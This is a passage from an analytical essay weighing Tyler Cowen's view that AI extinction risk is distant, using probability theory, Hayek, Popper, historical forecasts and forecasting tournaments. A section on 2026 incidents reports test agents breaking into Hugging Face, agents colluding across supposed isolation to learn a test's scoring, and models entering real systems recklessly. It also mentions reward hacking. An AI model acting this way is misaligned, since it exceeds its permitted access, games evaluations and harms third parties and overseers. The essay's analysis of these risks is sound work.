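- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever the weather. On its own, bet A is worth taking only if the chance of rain is below 60%, and bet B only if it is above 40%. The person's range of probabilities extends to both sides of each threshold, so they seem free to refuse A and then refuse B, giving up a certain $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, and he says a similar pair of bets exists for any range. The person could avoid the loss by always betting on the midpoint, 45%. But then their behaviour would be as precise as a Bayesian's,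 and the midpoint is as arbitrary as the single probability they had refused to give.

Ranges still have defenders. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, and Chandler argues that a slightly weaker principle than Elga's is compatible with at least one imprecise model. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines a second difficulty, which matters more for a thorough agnostic. If a range starts at 0 to 100%, it includes some probability assignments that no finite amount of evidence moves far, so the range can stay as wide as it was whatever the person learns. An agnostic who wants to be able to learn about AI has to rule something out at the start.

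### Unknown and unlikely

One can assess Cowen's phrase "a distant possibility" without settling this dispute. A Bayesian who uses it needs a reason for giving extinction a low probability. Someone who holds a range of probabilities can use the phrase only if the top of the range is low, as in 0.01% to 2% but not 1% to 40%. Ruling out everything above 2% requires evidence against the higher figures, and our inability to predict the future doesn't provide it.

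If nobody can give a probability for extinction, it does not follow that the probability is low. Someone who is truly agnostic cannot call extinction either unlikely or likely. Kay and King likewise distinguish radical uncertainty from "long tails", their term for well-defined events whose low probability people can estimate, such as a long losing streak at roulette.

Keynes's first example was the prospect of a European war. In February 1937 he wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating its probability. The war began in September 1939, but he had not meant that it was coming, or that it was a remote prospect.

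### Popper, Hayek and what people can still predict

In his post, Cowen added "(Popperian?)" after the phrase "inner Hayekian". He did not say which ideas he meant, but Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper each made an argument about prediction that fits.

Popper argued in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he reasoned, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who knew a future discovery in detail would already have made it. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* summarises this argument. It applies well to AI, since so much depends on what researchers learn.

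But Popper thought that social scientists could still predict that certain developments would take place under certain conditions. In the words of the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, he accepted predictions of the form "if you want A, do B" and rejected those of the form "A will happen". The usual warning about AI is that if people build systems far more capable than themselves before they know how to align them, they will probably lose control. Popper's argument does not rule out this conditional prediction. It does undermine confidence about whether the condition will hold, because nobody can know today whether researchers will solve alignment in time. It therefore counts equally against certainty of doom and certainty that alignment will be solved.

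Hayek's version is more useful here because he said what remains predictable. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he argued that a market depends on more particular facts than any observer can collect. Economists can therefore make only "pattern predictions", which describe the general features of an outcome without its details. For example, they can say under what conditions supply will match demand, but not what the price of each good will be. He insisted that such predictions still have content, since events can prove them false.

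He illustrated this with a ball game between a few people of about equal skill. To predict the result, an observer would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, which nobody can do. But an observer who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one the players are playing and what kinds of moves to expect.

The claim that humans lose control to more capable systems has the form of a pattern rather than a detail, because it includes no date, company or method and describes only a relation between two kinds of agent. Hayek's example suggests why someone might predict this pattern. He specified that the players were about equally skilled. If one side were far better, an observer could name the likely winner without foreseeing individual moves.

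The comparison with a game is the weak point. Hayek's observer knows the rules and can see that the players are competing, but people disagree about whether AI will compete with humans at all. A very capable system that pursues no goals of its own would not be an opponent. Calling the claim a pattern therefore shows that people may be able to predict this kind of thing, but not that the prediction is right. Predicting extinction also takes a further argument, because extinction is a more specific outcome than loss of control.

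Hayek's lecture supports Cowen better on policy than on the size of the danger. Hayek warned that people who wrongly think they can shape society to their liking will do harm and create new powers of coercion in the attempt. A worldwide system for licensing computing power is the sort of project he distrusted. But one of his main complaints was that economists had disregarded what was probably the true cause of unemployment because nobody could confirm it with measurements, so he would hardly have accepted that a danger is small because nobody can quantify it.

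### How specific is extinction?

The best defence of Cowen relies on the word "specific" in his remark that all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely. He is right about specific scenarios. A story in which a particular company's model escapes in 2031, hires a laboratory and releases a virus is improbable because each added detail can only lower its probability. The same applies to the "nine-part argument" he mocks. If all nine steps have to hold, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 39% chance of holding. At 80% a step, the chance is 13%. Someone who has just accepted each step of a long argument in turn can feel that it is much stronger than that.

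Someone defending Cowen cannot rely too heavily on this arithmetic, since it uses probabilities that an agnostic declines to give. It also covers only one route to disaster, while the probability of extinction includes every route, even those nobody has thought of. Kay and King make the equivalent point about COVID-19. People knew that pandemics were likely, but nobody knew enough to attach a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. Anyone who dismissed pandemics because every particular story about one sounded far-fetched would have been wrong.

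Cowen applies the word "distant" to "existential risk from AI", which is a whole class of futures rather than a specific scenario. He then adds that all the possibilities are distant. That can be true of many narrow scenarios at once, but not of broad classes that together cover every possible future. Humanity either suffers an existential catastrophe from AI or does not. If the chance that it does is at most 2%, the chance that it does not is at least 98%, which is not a distant possibility.

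A defender could still argue that extinction is itself a narrow target, because killing everyone would require reaching every island, submarine and remote village, whereas people could survive in countless ways. This is a serious argument, but it depends on its proponents' claim to know how hard it is to kill everyone. It also does not cover a permanent loss of control that people survive.

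## How well the effects of new technologies can be foreseen

Cowen's first premise is that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes ahead, and that nobody will do better with AI beyond the short term. There is a fair amount of evidence on this, and it supports a weaker premise.

### Printing, fossil fuels and fire

Some people foresaw part of what printing would do. In the 1470s a Venetian friar, Filippo de Strata, urged the city's ruler to act against printers because their cheap books were corrupting the young. In 1485 the archbishop of Mainz, Gutenberg's city, began to censor German translations of religious works, and two years later Pope Innocent VIII ordered printers to get the Church's approval before they published. So within about thirty years of the Gutenberg Bible, churchmen understood that the press could spread ideas faster than they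 could control them, but they did not predict Luther, the Wars of Religion or modern science.

The record on fossil fuels is similar. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines, and there is no sign that its buyers foresaw railways. In 1791 the physician Erasmus Darwin predicted in verse that steam would soon "drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car". He was right about barges and cars, though he also expected steam to power flying chariots. Fire is no evidence either way, because people controlled it long before anyone could write and nobody knows what they expected from it.

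Cowen is therefore right about the remote consequences he lists. But contemporaries anticipated some near-term uses and some broad dangers. The usual warning about AI is more like the archbishop's worry than a forecast of the Thirty Years' War.

A few people have foreseen some of a technology's effects. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that British coal consumption could not keep growing at 3.5% a year, since a century of such growth would raise it from about 84 million tons a year to 2.6 billion. He expected rising costs to end Britain's industrial lead, and thought more efficient engines would only increase the demand for coal. British output peaked in 1913 at under 300 million tons, when the United States was already producing more. Jevons had also considered petroleum as a substitute for coal, but dismissed it.

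The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. Today's best estimate is about 3°C. Arrhenius knew that burning coal released the gas, but he expected it to build up very slowly and thought a warmer climate would be pleasant.

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever one struck it, the reaction would multiply and could release enormous energy. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not know which element would work, and nobody discovered that uranium nuclei split until the end of 1938.

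Each of these men reasoned from a mechanism he understood, and each was wrong or ignorant about much of what surrounded it. But such cases are easy to collect if one starts from what happened and searches backwards for somebody who predicted it, because that method leaves out the failed predictions. Paul Ehrlich also reasoned from a mechanism in *The Population Bomb* (1968) when he wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In the same month that Szilard had his idea, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, publicly dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Someone who heard both men in 1933 would have had good reason to believe Rutherford. Cowen's examples are also a biased sample, because he picked technologies that are famous for having changed everything.

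A fairer test would score a whole batch of old forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* examines why this is difficult. Many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong, and this problem tends to be worse for longer-range forecasts. Others are clear enough to score. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Population changes slowly, however, so this accuracy may not carry over to forecasts about radical technologies.

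### Predicting the winner without the moves

Szilard could foresee a chain reaction without knowing which element would sustain it. Chess is the standard illustration of this kind of foresight in the AI debate, and Yudkowsky has long used it. A novice playing a world champion cannot predict the champion's moves, because if he could, he would play as well as the champion. But he can be almost certain he will lose.

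Chess ratings make the point exact. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91 per game. A champion rated 2,800 has an expected score of 0.99997 against a beginner rated 1,000, so the champion would fall about three points short of a perfect score over 100,000 games. A wider gap makes the result easier to predict, even though the beginner is less able to foresee the champion's moves.

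This argument answers the objection that a forecaster must be able to describe how an AI would defeat humanity before predicting that it would. Like Hayek's pattern predictions, it concerns the general form of an outcome. But applying it to AI requires several assumptions that hold automatically in chess. One, as with Hayek's ball game, is that the two sides are opponents. Chess players also start with equal pieces, and the game has no hidden information or chance, so skill decides nearly everything. In a conflict with AI, humans would start with the power stations, the factories and the armies. Even a chess champion will usually lose to a decent club player after giving up a queen and both rooks, and nobody knows how large a material advantage superior intelligence can overcome outside chess.

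Losing control to AI is also less clearly defined than losing at chess, and it need not mean extinction. Chess ratings are based on millions of games that people have played, but there is no comparable record of people competing with machines that outthink them at everything.

### Forecasts over twenty-five years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 possible secessions and border changes over the same periods. The researchers had chosen events that were uncommon but not extremely rare. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear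 questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Average over all three periods | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
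| Brier score, borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Share of "more likely than not" nuclear forecasts that proved wrong | 23% | 45% |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it clearly better than non-specialists did, and they raised fewer false alarms. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage on that subject, where accuracy declined with time about two and a half times as fast as it did for proliferation. Both specialists and non-specialists still forecast border changes better than a rule that gave every case the average rate of change, even though the rule used averages that nobody could have known in advance.

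Cowen suspects that people who spend a long time thinking about the far future become too gloomy, and one result bears on this. A danger with a 1% chance of occurring each year has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a century, if the years are independent. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this arithmetic requires, so they tended to understate how risks accumulate. However, their estimates of nuclear proliferation were too high overall.

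Tetlock and colleagues were modest about their results because the samples were small, the period was fairly calm, and they had deliberately chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance. The forecasters also answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse for rare events, and 65% of all the answers were zero. The study still contradicts the idea that forecasting 25 years ahead is hopeless whatever the subject. But Cowen's premise concerns only radical technological change, which is much harder to forecast than the spread of a known weapon to a list of known candidates. A defender of Cowen could reasonably say that forecasting AI will be more like forecasting border changes, or harder.

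### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to forecast extinction ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, described the results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

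The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay prizes, so on long-run questions they rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say, as Hadshar explains in an account of the AI results written with the institute. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| Median estimate by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
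|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The figures for AI in the right-hand column come from about thirty AI specialists. Their estimate of the risk of extinction is roughly eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, with money offered for good arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because they would never face the embarrassment of being shown the right answer.

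The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly, eleven on each side. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. Both groups also thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to arrive by 2100. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and like Cowen they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned from the fate of other species after humans appeared.

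Someone on Cowen's side could argue that if careful people can study the same material for weeks and still differ by a factor of more than a hundred, their estimates do not look like measurements of anything. The choice of participants probably also affected the results. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when respondents were asked for odds instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to such questions, but nobody had tested that.

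Yet the results do not show that the risk is "distant" enough to be comforting. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about one chance in 260 that AI kills nearly everyone this century, and it comes from the more sceptical group. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 project said they found their own low figures worryingly high. The participants could not agree on a probability, but few of them thought that ignorance settled the question.

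### What the forecasters got wrong about AI

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
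| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier contest with the same outcome, in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Professional superforecasters underestimated the scores the most. Machine learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

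Forecasters also overestimate some technologies. In the tournament, they expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple extension of the current trend. This fits Cowen's remark that people can predict the short term imperfectly, though the remark overstates how well they predict AI.

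### Does foreseeing progress help in foreseeing disaster?

Aschenbrenner used Cowen's own record to question his later claim that nobody could predict existential risk. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, had argued that AGI could come soon. Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt and suggested, in Aschenbrenner's paraphrase, that nobody could predict such a thing. AI then advanced quickly. Aschenbrenner granted that many people had made the same mistake, that a 2013 book of Cowen's had stressed the importance of AI, and that Cowen had since graciously changed his mind.

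He added that many of those who had foreseen the progress were now worried about control. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and others had built GPT-3 and written the main paper on scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data. They then left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety. Cowen could not dismiss them as bloggers with a nine-part argument, because they had built the systems themselves.

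The forecasting record of people who worry about AI is a good reply to somebody who treats every forecast about AI as noise, but it is weaker as evidence of danger. A person who expects AI to become very powerful has more reason both to predict rapid progress and to worry about it, so the two opinions tend to go together whether or not the worry is sound. Not everyone who predicts rapid progress is worried, though. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted it for decades and is mostly optimistic about the result. The heads of AI companies may also benefit when people believe that their products are formidable.

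The main objection is that short-run forecasts and forecasts of extinction draw on different knowledge. A researcher who predicts next year's test scores can extend a curve and will soon learn whether the prediction was right. Extinction has no such curve, and depends on whether researchers solve alignment, what goals the systems turn out to have and how governments respond. The tournament gives this objection some support, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. But this finding doesn't favour the sceptics, because it removes a reason to prefer the superforecasters for their record as well as a reason to trust the worried experts.

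Mistakes about AI progress still matter to the risk estimates, because many people's estimates depend on when they expect AGI. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading writer on the subject, would say by 2030 that AGI existed. Hadshar reports that when the organisers asked participants to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and that of the small group of experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. By their own reasoning, people who had expected slow progress and saw fast progress should have raised their estimates severalfold. That would still leave most superforecasters far below Alexander's 33%.

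Scoring can also mislead when the event being forecast is a catastrophe. In Tetlock's 1997 group, the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists would have scored worse if one had broken out. Both groups thought a decade without nuclear war was the most likely outcome, so the fact that it happened is only weak evidence about which group estimated the risk more accurately. Likewise, each year in which AI does not kill everyone is only weak evidence about which forecasts of that risk are more accurate.

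### Forecasting contests and incidents in 2026

Cowen has himself made a good forecast about AI. The statistician Nate Silver predicted on a podcast that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that Cowen said one or two. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its ongoing test. The institute cautioned that it was extrapolating from human forecasts last collected in 2024.

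Direct contests between people and machines gave similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance, down from a lead of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) noted that a bot was in first place on 20 August in the site's summer cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second, the first time an AI had won the cup.

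These contests do not show that any human or machine can predict events far ahead. The questions in Metaculus's spring contest concerned events between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Alexander pointed out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that a contest can rank forecasters against each other, but a high hit rate means nothing until one knows how hard the questions were. The best forecaster in the world may still be unable to foresee extinction.

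The incidents of 2026 are better evidence because they bear on a prediction. Safety researchers had warned for years that capable systems would pursue their goals in ways nobody had approved and take access they had not been given. Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay linked to a demonstration of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by a route its designers did not intend, and to a report on power-seeking AI.

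In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they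 did.

The warning was right in general, and the comparison of AI systems with sharp knives, which seemed natural in early 2023, now looks poor. But the details of the warning fit less well. The agents in the first case apparently wanted information about a test and showed no sign of seeking lasting power. The tests had also asked the models to break into computers, so part of the failure was where they did it. A fair count would also include warnings that came to little. In 2019 OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of it.

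The effect of such incidents on an estimate of extinction should depend on how much more likely they are in a world heading for extinction than in one that is not. If they are twice as likely, someone who started at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, should move to odds of 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. But reckless agents may be about as likely in a world where AI remains manageable, in which case the estimate should hardly change. It should even fall if early failures of this kind mainly frighten companies and governments into precautions they would otherwise have skipped.

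## Counting scenarios and choosing base rates

Revising an estimate of extinction risk requires a starting estimate. One simple way to get one is to list the possible futures and treat them as equally likely. Another is to count how similar cases turned out in the past. Both methods can give almost any answer, and Alexander thought Cowen might be relying on one of them.

### Dividing up the future

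Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that the risk from AGI can be "put on a par" with other distant possibilities. He gave no figure, but on one of Alexander's readings he meant that extinction is one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, with a chance of about 1%. Getting from "on a par" to 1% requires the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another.

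The principle is sometimes reasonable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), a prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant who knows nothing else should give each door a probability of 1/3. But the philosopher of science John Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that Keynes, who named the principle in 1921, immediately warned that it could lead to contradictions. The probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided, and the principle gives no rule for dividing them.

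| How someone divides the future | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| A hundred different futures, one of which is extinction | 1% |
| Humanity goes extinct, or it does not | 50% |
| Humans keep control; AI takes control and spares us; AI takes control and does not | 33% |

These figures come from the same lack of knowledge about AI. The 33% matches Alexander's estimate only by coincidence, since he reached his by weighing arguments. A pessimist could list ninety-nine ways for AI to kill everyone and one way for people to survive, and get a 99% chance of extinction.

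The classic illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia adapts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. Nobody knows anything else about the cubes. If all lengths are treated as equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side shorter than half a foot is 1/2. But a half-foot cube has faces of 1/4 of a square foot, and the possible areas run from 0 to 1 square foot, so treating all areas as equally likely gives 1/4. Doing the same with volume gives 1/8, but one event cannot have three different probabilities.

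Forecasts of AI can go wrong in the same way. Suppose somebody knows only that AGI will take between 10 and 40 years. If they spread their probability evenly over the years, the chance that it arrives within 20 years is 1/3. They could instead spread it evenly over the possible speeds of progress, meaning the share of today's remaining work that researchers finish each year, which must be between 2.5% and 10%. AGI arrives within 20 years if the speed is above 5%, which covers two-thirds of the range, so the chance is now 2/3.

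### The alien starship

Alexander attacked the hundred-scenarios argument with a story. Astronomers spot an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. The aliens may want to share their technology, study humans, convert them to a religion or buy uranium for the ship's reactor. They may have died long ago, or they may thrive at 800°F and be on their way to settle Venus. With enough effort one can list a hundred possibilities, and the aliens kill everybody in only one of them. If counting scenarios were a sound way to estimate probability, the chance of that would be 1%, and thinking of another hundred harmless possibilities would cut it to about 0.5%.

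Thinking up more scenarios does not make the ship any safer. Alexander objected that the items on such a list are neither equally specific nor equally likely. In one scenario he invented, a religion obliges the aliens to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years. This is much more specific than "they want to study us", so the two should not count equally.

He also used the ship to argue that a lack of precedents is not reassuring. No alien starship has ever come to Earth, so there is no record of how often they kill people, yet nobody would conclude that this one is harmless.

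The story refutes both inferences, but it does not show that AI is dangerous. A starship would alarm people partly because they would know that its builders could cross interstellar space and were therefore far more powerful than humans. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be that powerful, or ever have purposes of its own, can agree with everything Alexander says about the ship and still not worry about AI.

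### Is there a right way to divide?

One possible defense of the principle of indifference is to apply it only to the most finely divided possibilities, which works for two tossed coins. Treating "no heads, one head, two heads" as equally likely gives each a chance of a third, but "one head" can happen in two ways, so its chance is a half. Norton observes that the finer list is right only because of how people toss coins. If the two coins are in a collector's display, the collector probably wants visitors to see both sides, so "one head" is almost certain.

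There is no finest way to divide the future into scenarios, because one can always split a scenario by adding another detail. Mowshowitz suggested in his reply to Cowen that a truly agnostic person might consider all possible arrangements of matter, most of which contain nothing that people value. But the same count would give humanity almost no chance of surviving until next week, whether or not anybody builds AI, because most arrangements of matter contain no people.

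Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* shows that very fine divisions also make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens in the world, each black or white, and the first 100 seen are black. If every arrangement of colours is equally likely, the chance that the other 900 are all black is still only 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰. Schwarz nevertheless thinks that some version of the principle must be right. If only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed a murder, and there is no other evidence, it would be unreasonable to feel sure that it was the gardener. Schwarz therefore suggests giving equal starting probabilities to possibilities that are equally simple and equally specific.

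This would rule out the gingerbread religion as an equal partner on Alexander's list. But Schwarz admits that the rule's implications are unclear for the cube factory, and they are no clearer for AI. "Humans keep control" sounds as simple as "AI takes control", yet each phrase covers a huge variety of worlds. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed looking instead for probabilities that stay the same when one restates the problem in an equivalent form. That sometimes helps with physical problems that have enough symmetry, but nobody has found a comparable symmetry among possible futures. Shackel argues in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that there are only two strategies for rescuing the general principle from such puzzles, and that one leading attempt fails.

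### Alexander's 50% rule

The same objection applies to Alexander's own rule that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50%. His example on Astral Codex Ten was the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" The rule is the principle of indifference applied to a statement and its denial.

Keynes had already shown that the rule can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose someone has no idea what colour a book's cover is. By the rule, there is a 50% chance that it is red, a 50% chance that it is black and a 50% chance that it is blue, which adds up to 150%. One gets the same total for AI by giving 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little".

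Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, met people who insisted that the chance of a total nuclear war in the next hundred years was 50/50 because nothing like it had happened before. He suggested asking them about the following century, and then about the two centuries combined. They would have to answer 50% each time. Those answers are compatible only if both centuries have a war or neither does, which nobody believes.

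A member of the forum The Motte raised another problem in *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024). If each bloxor independently has a 50% chance of being greeblic, the chance that at least 70 out of 100 are greeblic is only about 0.004%. Someone who claims to know nothing about bloxors would then be almost certain that fewer than 70 are greeblic. Another member replied that one can instead treat the proportion of greeblic bloxors as unknown. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, each bloxor still has a 50% chance of being greeblic, and the chance of at least 70 rises to 31%. This is consistent, but it gives "all 100 bloxors are greeblic" a probability of about 1%, so the 50% rule cannot hold for every statement.

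According to the same discussion, Alexander replied in a post for paying subscribers that people should be neutral only about elementary statements, not compound ones. A critic asked how anyone could tell whether a statement was elementary without understanding its terms. Alexander's reply would also require him to give up his 50% for AI, because extinction is clearly a compound outcome. Somebody has to build a sufficiently powerful system, and that system has to do something that kills everyone.

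His better defence is that nobody is totally ignorant about AI. In a later post, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he wrote that zero knowledge would mean a probability of 50%, and that people who find this absurd are drawing on things they know, such as that most technologies do not destroy the world and that the world has lasted for eons. He accepted that this should give AI a low starting probability, though a higher one than a new way of cracking walnuts. On this reading, the 50% was a way to make anybody with a different figure explain what they knew, not an estimate of the risk from AI.

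That is a fair demand of anyone who calls a risk distant, but it does not depend on the 50% figure. Alexander also moves somewhat closer to Cowen in the later post, because he now starts from the good record of past technologies, which in 2023 he had treated as one arbitrary base rate among others. He still gave a 20% chance that AI would kill everyone before 2100.

Norton agrees with the principle of indifference that people who have no reason to prefer one possibility to another should not prefer it, but sees no need to express this with probabilities. In complete ignorance, "red", "not red" and "red or black" all have the same support. Probabilities cannot represent this, because the probability of "red or black" has to be the sum of the probabilities of "red" and "black". An agnostic who follows Norton could not accept Alexander's 50%.

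### Many stories with one ending

An outcome, such as a pandemic, can be likely even if every particular way of reaching it is unlikely. With a red die and a blue die, each exact throw, such as a three on the red and a four on the blue, has a 1 in 36 chance. Six of those throws add up to seven, so a total of seven has a 1 in 6 chance.

In some cases, though, more uncertainty does lower a probability. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a LessWrong post, describes two satellites that look likely to collide when they are tracked accurately. As the tracking gets worse, the calculated chance of a collision eventually falls, because the satellites are tiny and would miss each other in nearly all the positions they might be in. Engineers call this probability dilution. The post treats it as a serious error, since bad data does not make satellites safer. Several commenters replied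 that there was no paradox, because any two given satellites are very unlikely to collide, and someone with worthless data should use that low base rate.

The commenters' arithmetic was right, but their low figure is justified only because we know that space is mostly empty. Cowen's inference would therefore work if people knew that extinction, like a collision, happens on only a small share of the possible paths, but Mowshowitz believes that this is true of survival instead.

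Mowshowitz said that his worry does not depend on particular stories, though he takes some seriously, including ones in which an AI wins before anybody realises there is a contest. He expects control over the future to pass by default to minds more capable than people, and he calls this result robust, meaning that one can reject most of the details in any given story and still expect it. He was a little less sure of it than of the rule that raising a price lowers the quantity people buy, but he thought the two were "not that different".

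Mowshowitz supported this with Cowen's own example of fire. When people first controlled fire, an observer could not have foreseen the whole of human history, but could reasonably have predicted that humans would harness more and more of nature, multiply, and destroy much of what other animals needed. Mowshowitz noted that the Greeks told a similar story. In the version of the Prometheus myth he learned, the gods forbade humans to have fire because it would let humans displace the gods, as the gods had displaced the Titans.

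The claim that losing control would be disastrous is a separate one. Mowshowitz argues that Earth suits people so well because people have shaped it without any rival intelligence working against them. He expects that if something else did the shaping, most results would be worthless by human standards, and a good one would require specific things to go right.

Here he comes close to counting scenarios himself. Most conceivable goals leave out human welfare, but developers do not pick goals at random. Similarly, most settings of a neural network that fit its training examples would do badly on new examples, but the networks that training produces usually do well on them. The risk depends on which goals training tends to produce, and counting the possible bad goals is little help in predicting that.

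The stories about extinction also share premises. A pessimist might collect 200 separate stories, each with a 0.1% chance, and add them up to get 20%. But if all of them require an AI that acts against its makers' wishes, and the chance of ever building one is 5%, the total cannot be more than 5%. Mowshowitz's conclusion would fail if a premise that all the stories need were false, even though it can hold when many of their details change.

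Optimists can use the same reasoning in reverse. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, another LessWrong post, lists the reasons people give for not worrying. Superintelligent AI may never arrive, it may be unable to take over, it may not want to, or people may solve the problem in time. Any one of these would prevent a hostile takeover, and an optimist does not have to know which. If each has a 40% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that none is true is about 13%.

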